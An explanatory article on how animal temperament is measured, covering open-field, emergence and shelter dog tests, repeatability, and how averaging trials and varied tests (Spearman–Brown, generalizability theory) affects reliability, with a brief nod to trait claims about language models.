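# Single tests and aggregated batteries in judging animal temperament, and what they imply for trait claims about language models

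## What does a temperament test measure, and what can be averaged?

Animal temperament, which biologists also call animal personality, consists of differences in behaviour between individuals that persist over time and across situations. Some rats cross an unfamiliar space at once and others stay by the wall. If the same rats still differ in this way a month later, and also when they meet a strange object or a brightly lit compartment, the difference is part of their temperament. Researchers study temperament in rodents, birds, fish, farm animals, monkeys and dogs, for purposes ranging from testing drugs to deciding which dogs a shelter can offer for adoption.

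Researchers can't observe temperament directly, so they infer it from behaviour, often from one short test that each animal takes once. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, raise much the same problem, because people describe a model as honest or cautious based on its responses to a set of written scenarios. The problem is easier to picture with animals because the tests are physical and simple.

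### Three tests

The open field is a bare arena with walls that prevent escape. The psychologist Calvin Hall introduced it in the early 1930s, and Walsh and Cummins (1976), in *The Open-Field Test*, counted it among the most widely used instruments in animal psychology. An experimenter moves a rat or mouse from its home cage to the arena and records what it does. According to *Measuring Anxiety-Like Behaviors in Rodent Models of Traumatic Brain Injury*, a typical arena is 40 cm square for a mouse and a metre square for a rat, and a trial lasts from two minutes to an hour. Rodents mostly keep close to the walls. The common measures are distance travelled, rearing on the hind legs, freezing, the number of droppings and the share of time spent in the exposed centre.

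Hall used defecation as an index of timidity. In 1976 Walsh and Cummins listed more than 50 measures that researchers had taken in the open field, and complained that researchers often had not proved what the measures stood for. Small details of the set-up also affected behaviour. Animals generally moved less under bright light, yet fewer than a third of the articles mentioned the lighting. In one experiment rats spent more time on the side of the arena nearest the person who had reared them, and the effect depended on smell rather than sight.

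In the emergence test, an animal that leaves a shelter quickly counts as bold, and one that leaves slowly counts as shy. Ramadan, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of genetic polymorphisms with boldness, stress response, and route efficiency*, gave the test to 137 homing pigeons. They put each bird in a small cardboard box behind an opaque shutter, waited three minutes, removed the shutter and timed how long the bird took to step out into an unfamiliar passage with a pile of grain at the far end. They removed the bird as soon as it emerged, so that eating the grain would not teach it to come out faster next time. If a bird stayed inside for ten minutes, they ended the trial. They tested each bird again 36 days later.

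A time limit can hide differences between animals. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, the researchers gave each fish five minutes to leave its shelter, and in 95 of 158 trials the fish did not leave on its own. They scored all of those trials as 300 seconds, although some of the fish might have come out a minute later and others not for an hour. The researchers dropped exit time from their analysis and blamed the short trial.

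Animal shelters test dogs with a series of short subtests, usually a few days after the dog arrives. SAFER is one such evaluation, common in the United States, and the ASPCA, an American animal-welfare charity, publishes a manual for it. Emily Weiss designed it after the Kansas Humane Society asked in 1999 for an aggression assessment that would be short, accurate and cheap. The original version had six items and took less than six minutes, with one member of staff as assessor and another as observer. A seventh item was added later. According to the National Canine Research Council, the assessor begins by holding the dog's head and gazing into its eyes, then gently grasps its fur. Most shelter evaluations also include a food subtest, in which the assessor pulls the bowl away with a rubber or plastic hand on a stick.

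Staff give each response a number. On one item of the ASPCA worksheet, a dog scores 3 if it repeatedly turns away from a touch and tries to leave, 4 if it panics, yelps and keeps trying to get out, and 5 if it growls or tries to bite.

The many other tests of this kind include restraint, competition for food, a novel object and the approach of an unfamiliar human, all listed on a laboratory page at UC Davis. Most of these tests deliberately put the animal under some strain, on the view that personality shows most clearly in novel and unpredictable situations.

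### From behaviour to temperament

In *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution*, Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007) proposed a working definition for biologists in which temperament is the phenomenon that individual differences in behaviour are consistent over time and/or across situations. Each animal's behaviour can change as long as the differences between animals persist. For example, every rat in a group may run less on its third visit to the open field, but the differences have persisted if the most active rats are still the most active.

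If temperament means behavior that is consistent over time and/or across situations, a rat that keeps to the wall of the open field every week meets the definition, even though it may behave like any other rat everywhere else. Calling it a timid animal requires consistency across situations as well.

A trait is an individual's lasting tendency, while a state is its condition at the moment of testing. Hunger is a state, and Réale and colleagues point out that it can make an animal explore more or take more risks than usual. The pigeon researchers changed the feeding routine so that no bird ate in the loft until the day's tests were over. *Anxiety in Mice* distinguishes state anxiety, which a subject experiences at a particular moment and which rises in the presence of a threat, from trait anxiety, which lasts. A score from a single trial mixes the two. *Repeated behavioral testing and the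 use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety* (Varga, Pejtsik and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a standard rodent test mainly measures state anxiety, which depends on both the animal's lasting trait and the circumstances of the day.

A trial is one run of one test on one individual, and its occasion is when it takes place. The situation is the kind of test or circumstance in which someone observes the behaviour; for a language model, it is the scenario. A battery is a set of different tests that researchers give to the same individual and score together. SAFER is a battery, although its items follow one another within minutes. *Bold-shy personality traits of globally invasive, native and hatchery-reared fish* used a battery of three tests, which measured how soon each fish left a shelter, how soon it explored a new environment and how willingly it approached a predator.

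Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between individuals and not error. Biologists usually estimate it as repeatability. They measure the same behaviour in the same animals more than once, and divide the variance between individuals by the total variance:

R = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

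If exit times from a shelter have a variance of 4 between birds and a variance of 6 among the repeated trials of a single bird, R is 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.4. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, trace the idea to engineering and use the example of measuring a screw's width several times. The screw does not change between measurements, so all the variation within it is measurement error, whereas the variation within an animal also includes real responses to weather, noise or its own development. R is a ratio, so it can be low either because each animal is erratic or because the animals are steady but hardly differ from one another.

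Validity is the degree to which a score measures the trait it is named for and predicts behaviour outside the test. A score can be highly reliable without being valid. Suppose a rat covers a long distance in the open field every week, and the experimenter records it as a keen explorer. Réale and colleagues note the standing criticism that movement in such forced tests may reflect general activity or fear instead. If so, the label would be wrong even though the score is consistent.

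The emergence test is also hard to label. Ramadan and colleagues call a fast exit boldness, while *Does inbreeding affect personality traits?*, which reports nearly the same test in fish, uses the label "boldness/exploration". Réale and colleagues reserve boldness for reactions to situations that are risky but not new, and would classify behaviour in an unfamiliar space as exploration. Timing the exit more precisely will not settle which of these a pigeon's score reflects.

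### What a correlation means for ranking animals

Repeatability is the expected correlation between two measurements of the same individuals. A correlation of 0 means an animal's place on the first trial gives no information about its place on the second, and 1 means the two sets of scores line up perfectly, but values in between are easy to misjudge.

If researchers test 100 animals twice and divide them each time into a bolder half and a shyer half, chance alone would put 25 of the 50 animals from the first bolder half in the second. If scores follow a bell curve, that number rises to about 28 when the correlation between the tests is 0.2, 32 when it is 0.4, and 40 when it is 0.8. Under the same assumption, the bolder of two randomly chosen animals in the first test will be the bolder one again about 56% of the time at a correlation of 0.2, 63% at 0.4 and 80% at 0.8.

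A correlation of 0.2 barely improves on a coin toss for ranking any particular pair of animals, though in a large sample it may be enough to show that a trait exists. A correlation of 0.4 orders animals only loosely, and more than a third of pairs swap places. At 0.8, the ranking is good enough to pick out the extremes with some confidence, but it still gets one pair in five wrong. These errors matter a great deal to a shelter, which has to decide about one dog at a time.

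### Four ways to average

Aggregation means averaging or summing several measurements of the same individual into one score. It works because errors in different directions partly cancel, while whatever the measurements have in common remains. The psychologist Seymour Epstein listed the sources of error that aggregation can reduce, including unrepresentative occasions, situations, items of behaviour and judges, each of which calls for a different kind of repetition.

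The simplest way to average is to repeat the same test on other days. This averages out changes in the animal's state and accidents such as a slammed door or a rough transfer from the cage. Walsh and Cummins thought a single open-field trial "of doubtful value", partly because of an earlier finding that the distance an animal moved related differently to the other measures on the first day than on the second. That finding also shows a weakness of repetition. The arena is no longer novel on the second visit, so the animal's score now includes what it has learned. Researchers try to limit this with long gaps, as in the pigeon study, or with small changes to the test. *Does inbreeding affect personality traits?* used a mat of a different colour under the aquarium for the second run.

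Repeating a test does not average out effects specific to that test. A rat that is averse to bright light but otherwise unafraid will avoid the lit centre of the open field every time. Calculated repeatability will include this aversion because it is a stable difference between individuals, even though it is not general timidity. Statisticians call such variation individual-by-situation variance, because individuals rank differently in different situations. Only different tests can average it out. There are much better grounds for calling a rat "anxious" if it scores as anxious in the open field, on a raised maze with open arms and in a box with a dark and a lit compartment than if it does so three times in the open field.

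Averaging different tests helps only if they measure something in common. Réale and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether an animal that is bold when feeding is also bold towards predators. If the two kinds of boldness are not correlated, they would treat them as separate traits. Averaging them would then produce a number that describes neither. Epstein similarly warns that inappropriate aggregation can lower both reliability and validity.

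Researchers can also combine several behaviours from a single trial, such as the distance a rat covers, how often it rears and how long it spends in the centre of the arena. A combined score depends less on the quirks of any one measure. For example, a rat that freezes in the centre would look calm if judged only by its time there. But all the behaviours are recorded in the same few minutes. If the rat was frightened on the way to the arena, the fright may affect every one of them, and adding more measures will not help much.

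Finally, several people can score the same trial. Averaging their scores reduces the error in any one person's judgement of, say, whether a dog's body was "stiff". Nakagawa and colleagues treat variation between observers as a typical artefact of study design, which researchers may reasonably exclude from the total variation when estimating how consistent the animals are. For simple measures like distance, tracking software removes much of the observer error. But scoring one trial more accurately doesn't show whether the dog would have stiffened on another day, so high agreement between observers is weak evidence about temperament.

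A dog evaluation on one afternoon may contain seven subtests, but they are not independent measurements, because they all sample a single occasion. They vary the situation somewhat, since a stare, a touch and a threat to the food bowl are different provocations. But if the dog arrived two days earlier and has hardly slept, that affects all seven scores, and averaging them does not remove the effect. Maddie's Fund, an animal-welfare foundation, calls a temperament test "a snapshot in time" for this reason, and lists the effect of shelter stress on the dog's behaviour among the unknowns.

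Testing one rat in the open field on ten different days gives a precise estimate of how that rat behaves in the open field, but little idea of how it behaves anywhere else. Ten more days would only make the open-field estimate more precise.

Varga and colleagues gave their rats and mice three kinds of test, three times each over three weeks, in several different orders. They used separate scores for a single trial, the average of one test's repeats, and the average of all the tests. This design can be used to measure how much each kind of averaging contributes, but it requires nine trials per animal.

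Few shelters have time for anything like it. The ASPCA's *Shelter C-BARQ Evaluation Research* recommends collecting information from several people in several contexts, such as the kennel, a walk and a foster home. This varies the occasion, the situation and the observer, but the dogs no longer face identical conditions, which makes them harder to compare.

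## How much does one trial reveal about an animal?

A researcher can check a single trial by repeating the test and comparing the scores. If the first trial picked up something lasting, the second should rank the animals in roughly the same order. On average, the scores agree moderately well. A harder check is to give the animals a different test that is supposed to measure the same trait. There is less evidence on this, and most of it is less encouraging.

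### The same test given again

Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, pooled the repeatability estimates they could find in the biological literature up to July 2008. They excluded domesticated and zoo animals, and kept only studies that measured the same behaviour in the same individuals more than once. This left 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species, including crickets, tree frogs, great tits and elephant seals. Most of the studies had measured each animal twice. The average repeatability was 0.37, so a little over a third of the variation in scores came from stable differences between individuals. The 95% confidence interval for this average was 0.36 to 0.38, but repeatability varied much more than that between different kinds of behaviour.

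Few of the estimates behind Bell and colleagues' average repeatability of 0.37 come from temperament tests. Courtship supplied 327 of the 759 estimates and mate preference another 148, together 63% of the total. Only two studies measured exploration, one in great tits and one in chaffinches, and six measured reactions to predators, a class that included risk-taking. The average is therefore a rough guide to animal behaviour in general, and repeatability in the open field or the emergence test could be well above or below it. Later authors nevertheless treat 0.37 as the repeatability of animal personality. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses it as a benchmark.

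Bell and colleagues found that mating behaviour, habitat selection and aggression were the most repeatable, while activity, mate preference and migration were the least. They suggest that one reason mate preference scored low is that a female who has met several males in the first test knows more about the available males by the second, and may adjust her choice. Repeated open-field trials have the same problem, since an animal's experience of the first trial can change how it behaves in later ones.

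Behaviour was also more repeatable in the field than in the laboratory, in every subset of the data that Bell and colleagues checked. They had expected the opposite, since changing conditions outdoors should make each animal less consistent. They suggest that a varied environment lets individuals settle into different niches, which increases the differences between them and so raises repeatability. But some of the apparent consistency may come from the territory, since an animal that researchers watch twice in its own territory is in the same surroundings both times. The field advantage also does not hold for every species and behaviour. In one comparison of captive and wild crickets, only activity was appreciably repeatable in the wild.

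Bell and colleagues found that repeated measurements agreed better when taken within a year of each other than when taken more than a year apart, but only after they excluded two very large studies. One followed habitat choice in 1,318 kestrels across years and found a repeatability of 0.58. The other measured courtship in 972 fruit flies over a short interval and found low repeatability. A year is a coarse cutoff for a set of species that includes insects that live for only a few weeks.

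Testing the animals more often did not raise repeatability (R), because R describes a single trial whether a study ran two trials per animal or sixty. Extra trials do make each animal's average score more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement.

Dogs are the best-studied case among domestic animals. *Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013) combined 822 estimates from 31 studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between two assessments of the same trait, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.50. The assessments were 21 weeks apart on average. This result does not show that dogs are more consistent than wild animals, because Fratkin and colleagues used a statistical model that allows the true correlation to differ from study to study, whereas Bell and colleagues assumed a single true value. Under that assumption, the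 correlation for dogs falls to 0.29.

Results also vary widely around the average. About two-thirds of the dog studies reported at least one consistent trait and at least one inconsistent one. In one study of newly adopted shelter dogs, separation anxiety correlated at 0.71 across two weeks, while fear of unfamiliar dogs correlated at 0.10. Another study found that dogs' confidence in fairly new surroundings correlated at 0.52 over two or three days and at 0.16 over one to three months.

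Dogs older than a year at the first test had an average consistency of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for puppies. In adults, consistency fell from 0.60 when the two assessments were less than ten weeks apart to 0.32 when they were more than 24 weeks apart. Puppies showed no such decline. Consistency was 0.38 for those retested as puppies, about eight weeks later on average, and 0.40 for those retested as adults, after about 48 weeks.

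Fratkin and colleagues argue that the value of puppy tests depends on the trait, and that the many dog experts who call the tests worthless are being too sweeping. Aggression in puppies had a consistency of 0.51, although only two studies measured it. Consistency was 0.24 for fearfulness and 0.16 for responsiveness to training. Trainability matters a lot to people choosing a dog, but at 0.16, a puppy that scores as more trainable than another will do so again only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

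In the dog studies, measures that combined several behaviours were no more consistent than measures of one behaviour, although averaging is usually expected to improve consistency. The two averages, 0.40 and 0.45, did not differ significantly. Fratkin and colleagues suspect that some researchers had combined behaviours that did not belong together. They could not check, because dog studies often don't report whether the parts of a combined score correlate.

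A standardized test of temperament can have higher repeatability than these averages. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* measured neophobia, the avoidance of new things, in many bird species by comparing their behaviour with and without a novel object present. The response to the object had a repeatability of 0.52 over time, which is well above 0.37, and the test is much more like the ones that temperament researchers use.

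Results from tests of learning, memory and attention are less repeatable. Cauchoix and colleagues gathered 44 studies of 25 species, including humans, and found that performance on the same task at different times had an average repeatability of 0.15. The average was 0.28 when they adjusted for test order, sex and age where they had that information. Only six of the studies had published a repeatability value, so the team calculated it for the other 38 from the original data, some of it unpublished.

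In part of their analysis, Cauchoix and colleagues found that published repeatability values were significantly higher than the ones they calculated themselves. Bell and colleagues, who relied on published estimates, looked for signs of publication bias and found none. But they conceded that many of their studies came from researchers who measured repeatability before studying the genetics of a behaviour, and who may have picked behaviours they already expected to be stable. For behaviours chosen at random, the true average could well be somewhat lower than their average of 0.37.

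### Different tests with the same label

A test can be highly repeatable without being valid. The dog data give a first estimate of how much consistency is lost when the test changes. The average correlation between assessments was 0.49 when both used exactly the same test and 0.27 when the second used a different test for the same trait. At these correlations, two dogs keep their order about 66% of the time with the same test and 59% with a different one.

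Some of that drop may have little to do with the tests themselves. A typical study assesses a dog in the shelter and later sends the new owner a questionnaire, so the place and the observer change along with the method. Fratkin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these effects. They also cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.20 between *different* behaviours in animals. Two tests of the same canine trait seem to agree only slightly better than that, though the comparison is loose because the species and methods differ.

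Cognitive tests show a different pattern, in which changing the task apparently does not lower repeatability. Cauchoix and colleagues also examined animals given different tasks meant to measure the same ability. Great tits, for instance, learned to reverse a rule about places and a rule about colours, and squirrels told colours apart on a touch screen and on solid objects. Average repeatability across such tasks was between 0.20 and 0.27, depending on the adjustments, no lower than when the same task was repeated.

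The agreement between different tasks may offer little reassurance, because the same-task figures were already low and the two sets of estimates came from partly different species and studies. A hungrier animal, or one more willing to work, may also do better on every task. Cauchoix and colleagues note that their interpretation assumes that motivation, motor skill and personality do not produce the agreement.

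*On the Validity of a Single (Boldness) Assay in Personality Research* (Beckmann and Biro, 2013) tested a single measure of boldness in two species of damselfish. Each fish took one emergence test, in which it could leave a holding container for a novel environment. The researchers then observed the same fish repeatedly in their home tanks, measuring how active each fish was and how soon it came out of its shelter after a disturbance. If the emergence test measures general boldness, a fish that left the container quickly should also have come out of its shelter quickly at home.

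The fish behaved very consistently in their home tanks, but their emergence scores did not correlate with either home-tank measure on the first, second or third observation. Some fish get used to a disturbance faster than others, but averages that allowed for this did not correlate with the emergence scores either. Beckmann and Biro concluded that researchers should not use a single emergence test to predict general boldness, and questioned the use of any single test in personality research.

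Noise in the tests is an obvious alternative explanation. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review of tests of animals' ability to suppress an impulse, points out that unreliable tasks can weaken a correlation even when they measure the same ability. Under the standard assumptions, the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

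where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores.

The effect is large at the repeatabilities typical of boldness tests. *A behavioural syndrome, but less evidence for a relationship with cognitive traits* reports repeatabilities for two measures of boldness in harvest mice, 0.26 for a scare test and 0.32 for an open-field test. The confidence interval for the scare test ran from 0 to 0.53. Even if both tests measured the same trait, single trials of each would correlate at only about 0.29. An observed correlation of 0.15 could therefore come from two traits that correlate at about 0.5, even though it would look like near-total disagreement.

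Noise is a weaker explanation for the damselfish result, because the home-tank scores were highly repeatable. If the emergence test had a repeatability of 0.37, the average for behaviour, and the home-tank averages contained almost no error, two measures of one trait should have correlated at about 0.6. Noise alone could hide the relationship only if the emergence test were much less repeatable than average, which can't be ruled out because each fish took it only once.

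The tests more likely measured different things. The container opened onto an unfamiliar place, while the home tank was familiar. Réale and colleagues distinguish exploration from boldness, so there is no reason to expect the scores to agree.

The bird neophobia study shows a similar problem within a single test. Birds that were slower than others to respond when the novel object was present also tended to be slower when it was absent, with a repeatability of 0.44 across the two conditions.

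A bird's score in the novelty test must therefore partly reflect something besides its reaction to novelty, such as hunger or general caution. In models that accounted for ecological factors, the novel-object response had a repeatability of 0.61, but the difference between a bird's two responses, which isolates neophobia, had a repeatability of only 0.27. The lower figure does not prove that neophobia itself is unstable, because subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise.

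Relationships between traits can also change as an animal grows up. In *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, Wuerz and Krüger tested birds across three life stages and found that individual traits were repeatable over the long term, but the correlations between them were unstable. So two tests that agree in young birds may no longer do so once those birds are adults.

Some researchers now design tests to check whether an animal performs consistently both within and across contexts. McCune, Blaisdell and colleagues (2023) did this with great-tailed grackles in *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts*, and used the birds' consistency as evidence about whether a task measures behavioural flexibility, as it is supposed to.

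### What a single trial is good for

Single trials can be useful because a repeatability of 0.37 is well above zero. A researcher who compares groups doesn't need an accurate score for each animal, because individual errors largely cancel in the group average. Suppose one population of birds is bolder on average than another by one standard deviation of the lasting trait. At a repeatability of 0.37, their average single-trial scores will differ by about 0.61 standard deviations, since noise widens the spread within each population. The researcher would need about 44 birds from each population to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 17 if measurement were perfect. Catching more birds is often easier than testing the same ones repeatedly. Bell and colleagues similarly advise researchers who want to estimate repeatability itself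 to measure more individuals on fewer occasions.

A large sample does not make a test more valid, however. If a fast exit reflects hunger, and one population is hungrier, testing a thousand birds will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Another argument for single trials is that repetition changes what the test measures. In *Do rapid assays predict repeatability in labile (behavioural) traits?* (2012), Biro trained some damselfish to retreat to a shelter from a simulated attack, then studied the fish in rapid, closely spaced tests. Critics replied that fish that had been through the training and then many tests might have got used to the threat, in which case their scores no longer reflected boldness. They added that individuals can differ in how fast they get used to things. On this view, only the first trial puts the animal in a really new situation.

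The objection is a good argument against averaging many trials run in quick succession, but it does not make a single trial reliable. A bad night or a rough transfer has its full effect on the first encounter, and a single trial has no later results to offset it. The later damselfish experiment also allowed for differences in how fast the fish got used to disturbance, and the emergence scores still predicted nothing about behaviour at home.

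A repeatability of 0.37 is poor for judging one animal. Suppose that scores and traits both follow bell curves, and that a pigeon leaves the box one standard deviation faster than average. The best estimate of its lasting tendency is only 0.37 standard deviations above average on the same scale, because most of its lead is probably luck. There is a more than one in five chance that its lasting tendency is below average. Compared with knowing only how much pigeons vary in general, one trial narrows the range of plausible values for this pigeon by about a fifth.

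Repeatability also describes a population, and some individuals in it behave more consistently than others. Bell and colleagues cite studies of rodents and birds in which rigid, routine-forming individuals behaved more repeatably than those that responded closely to their surroundings. A single score is a better guide to the rigid animals, but one trial can't show whether an animal is one of them.

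Errors are most common for extreme scores, which are the ones people usually act on. Suppose staff test 100 dogs and mark the ten with the highest scores for aggression. By chance alone, one of those ten would be in the top ten again in a second assessment. At the average correlation that Fratkin and colleagues found for identical tests, about three would be. If the second assessment used a different test for the same trait, about two would be.

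## Why does averaging help, and by how much?

A single trial with a repeatability of 0.37 ranks many animals in the wrong order. Averaging several trials corrects some of these errors, and the number corrected depends on which parts of a score change between trials.

### What cancels and what stays

A score in a temperament test is the sum of four parts:

score = average of all animals in that test + trait + individual-by-situation effect + error

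Error is everything that changes from trial to trial, including the animal's state on the day.

Suppose a rat is timid in general, which lowers its open-field score by 2 points. It also dislikes bright light more than most rats do, and this individual-by-situation effect lowers its score in the lit arena by another point. On Monday a door slams and its score drops 3 more points, to 6 below average. This last drop is error, and on days when the rat is calmer than usual the error is positive. Over many open-field trials the errors nearly cancel, and the rat's average settles about 3 points below that of the other rats, 2 for timidity and 1 for light.

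If the three parts that differ between animals are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of a single score. Summing k trials with independent errors multiplies the error variance by k, and dividing the sum by k divides that variance by k², so the average has 1/k of the original error variance. Averaging four trials cuts the error variance to a quarter and the typical error to a half. The trait and the individual-by-situation effect are the same in every trial of one test, so averaging those trials does not reduce either.

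### The Spearman–Brown formula

The gain in reliability follows directly. If a single trial has a total variance of 1 and a repeatability of r, stable differences between animals account for r and error accounts for 1 − r. Averaging k trials reduces the error to (1 − r)/k, so

reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, who published on the problem in 1910. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) explains that its original purpose was to estimate the reliability of an exam that pupils had taken only once. The examiner splits the exam into two halves, correlates the scores on them, and uses the formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the whole exam.

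The table applies the formula to two starting values. The first, 0.37, is the average repeatability that Bell and colleagues found for animal behaviour. The second, 0.20, is closer to the correlations psychologists have reported between single pieces of human behaviour.

| Trials averaged | Reliability if r = 0.37 | Reliability if r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
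| 7 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Early trials raise reliability most. At r = 0.37, the second trial raises it by 0.17 and the seventh by less than 0.03. Reaching 0.80 takes seven trials, and reaching 0.90 takes sixteen. At r = 0.20, the same levels take sixteen and thirty-six trials.

If scores follow a bell curve, a single trial with a repeatability of 0.37 will correctly rank two randomly chosen animals by lasting tendency about 71% of the time. Averaging seven trials raises this to about 85%, and averaging sixteen raises it to about 90%. The lasting tendency here includes any individual-by-situation effect, because the formula counts everything that recurs when the test is repeated as signal.

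The formula also works for shortening a test. If a set of ten trials has a reliability of 0.80, five of them will have a reliability of about 0.67. A researcher can use the formula to decide whether a longer protocol is worth the extra handling of the animals.

### Why noisy scores predict poorly

Random error weakens a test's correlation with later outcomes, just as it weakens the correlation between two tests. According to Del Giudice (2024), Spearman was the first to note this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. If the outcome contains no error, the formula given earlier for two noisy scores reduces to

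observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose a bird's lasting boldness correlates at 0.60 with how far it later travels from its birthplace, and that researchers measure the distance perfectly. A single boldness trial with a reliability of 0.37 will correlate with distance at about 0.36. The average of seven trials, with a reliability of 0.80, will correlate at about 0.54. More trials bring the observed correlation closer to 0.60 but can't raise it above that, because boldness is only one of the things that affect how far a bird travels.

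If the distance measurement is also noisy, averaging only the boldness trials will recover less of the true correlation. With a reliability of 0.50 for distance, seven boldness trials would produce a correlation of about 0.38, barely higher than one trial would produce if distance were measured perfectly.

Researchers can instead correct the correlation afterward by dividing it by the square root of the reliability. In this example, 0.36 divided by √0.37 gives back roughly 0.60. Adolph and Hardin (2006), in *Estimating Phenotypic Correlations*, developed a version for animal data that uses each trait's variance within and between individuals. They advise against using the corrected correlation to test whether a relationship exists, because that produces too many false positives. Their correction also doesn't suit scores that record an animal's best performance, such as maximum sprint speed,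 because extremes behave differently from averages.

The correction depends heavily on the estimate of reliability. An observed correlation of 0.36 is corrected to about 0.80 if researchers put the reliability at 0.20, but to about 0.51 if they put it at 0.50. Correction doesn't help a shelter that has to judge one dog, because that dog's score is as noisy as before.

In the boldness example, researchers would need about 57 birds with one trial each to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level. With seven trials each, they would need only about 25 birds but 175 trials. In Adolph and Hardin's simulations, when the total number of trials was fixed, it was generally better to run a few trials on many individuals, although more trials on fewer individuals were sometimes better for traits with low repeatability.

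### Repeating one test or varying the tests

The Spearman–Brown formula has only one error term, which is enough for a claim about how a rat behaves in the open field. To judge the rat's timidity in general, we need a separate error term for its dislike of bright light, which can also affect its behavior in that test.

Generalizability theory splits the variance of scores by source and predicts how reliable scores averaged over a given number of situations and occasions will be. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues gave the first full account of it in a 1972 book. Researchers developed it mainly for exams, but Huebner and Lucht point out in *Generalizability Theory in R* that the individuals being scored can also be animals.

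Situations and occasions are crossed when every animal takes every test on every occasion. With s situations and o occasions, the reliability of an animal's average score as a measure of the general trait is

G = V(individual) / [V(individual) + V(individual × situation)/s + V(individual × occasion)/o + V(residual)/(s × o)]

V stands for variance. The individual-by-occasion term covers good and bad days, which affect every test an animal takes that day. The residual contains whatever is left, such as a noise during one trial. Each error term shrinks only if the researcher samples more of its source, so adding occasions does not reduce the individual-by-situation term.

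As a made-up example, suppose the individual variance is 0.20, the individual-by-situation variance is 0.17 and the residual is 0.63, for a total of 1. Each trial takes place on its own day, so the residual includes the effects of good and bad days and the occasion term drops out. Two trials of the same test then correlate at 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.37, and two trials of different tests at 0.20.

If a researcher can run twelve trials per animal and uses them all on one test, the reliability for the general trait is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.17 + 0.63/12), or 0.47. With four tests given three times each, the individual-by-situation variance falls to 0.17/4 and the reliability rises to 0.68. With twelve different tests, it is 0.75.

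| Use of twelve trials | Reliability for the general trait | Reliability for behaviour in those same tests |
|---|---|---|
| One test, twelve times | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Four tests, three times each | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Twelve tests, once each | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The last column shows how well the average would correlate with a second average from the same tests. Its values run in the opposite direction. A researcher who judged the three plans by repeating them would choose twelve trials of one test, the worst plan for measuring a general trait.

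Both columns are correct, but for different questions. Lee and Harris explain that if a claim concerns only a fixed set of conditions, the interaction with those conditions counts as true variance, not error. A pharmacologist who wants to know how a drug affects behaviour in the open field can reasonably use the last column, but someone who wants to call a rat timid needs the middle one.

Repeating one test, however many times, can't raise the reliability for the general trait above 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.17), or 0.54. Five different tests, given once each, reach 0.56. If the individual-by-situation variance were zero, all three plans would be equally good, so the advantage of using different tests depends on how much individuals' rankings change from one test to another.

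In some human tests, people rank very differently from one task to another. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) reports the results of giving 186 schoolchildren three practical science tasks. The children measured how much water paper towels absorbed, worked out which electrical components were in a sealed box, and tested whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry places and light or dark ones. Most of the measurement error came from the choice of tasks, because a child who did well on one could do badly on another.

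But when each child does each task only once, a low score on the sealed-box task could reflect either a lasting difficulty with sealed boxes or a bad morning. Cronbach and others raised this objection to such results. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* reports a re-analysis that attributed the variation both to lasting differences between tasks and to changes in how the same child did on the same task from one occasion to another.

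The same problem affects the twelve-test plan. It gives the best measurement of the general trait if we already know the variances, but it can't estimate them, because each test happens only once and the 0.17 can't be separated from the 0.63. Lee and Harris describe the usual solution, which is to estimate the variances in a generalizability study and then use them to plan the tests that will inform decisions. The first study has to repeat at least some of its tests, as Varga and colleagues did with their rats and mice.

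These figures apply to ranking animals that all take the same tests. If a shelter instead rejects every dog that scores above 4, a harsher set of subtests will fail more dogs even if it ranks them perfectly. Differences in average score between tests then also count as error, as they do when different dogs take different tests. Lee and Harris call this absolute error, as opposed to the relative error that affects rankings.

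### When averaging falls short

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each measurement contains the same amount of the trait and the same amount of error. Adding a much noisier test can cancel the whole benefit of averaging. Suppose one test has a reliability of 0.37 and another test of the same trait has a reliability of 0.10. Their equally weighted average has a reliability of about 0.36, slightly worse than the better test alone. Averaging two tests as good as the first would have given 0.54. Giving the better test more weight raises the reliability of the unequal pair to only about 0.41.

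The measurements need not be identical, however. In *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, Ellis and Sijtsma showed that the reliability of a long test also rises at the rate the formula predicts when its items are drawn at random from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated. The items can differ in quality and even measure several things. But in the simulations, the formula sometimes overestimated the reliability of short tests that measured several things. This is a concern for temperament research, where a battery may contain only three or four tests, and researchers choose them for convenience or by tradition, not at random.

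Errors must also be independent, which they are not if a frightened dog takes all its subtests on one afternoon. Suppose that 0.13 of the 0.63 residual in the illustrative example comes from the animal's state on the day. Twelve different tests on twelve days still have a reliability of 0.75, but if the animal takes all twelve on the same day, the reliability falls to 0.52. No number of tests that day could raise it above 0.61.

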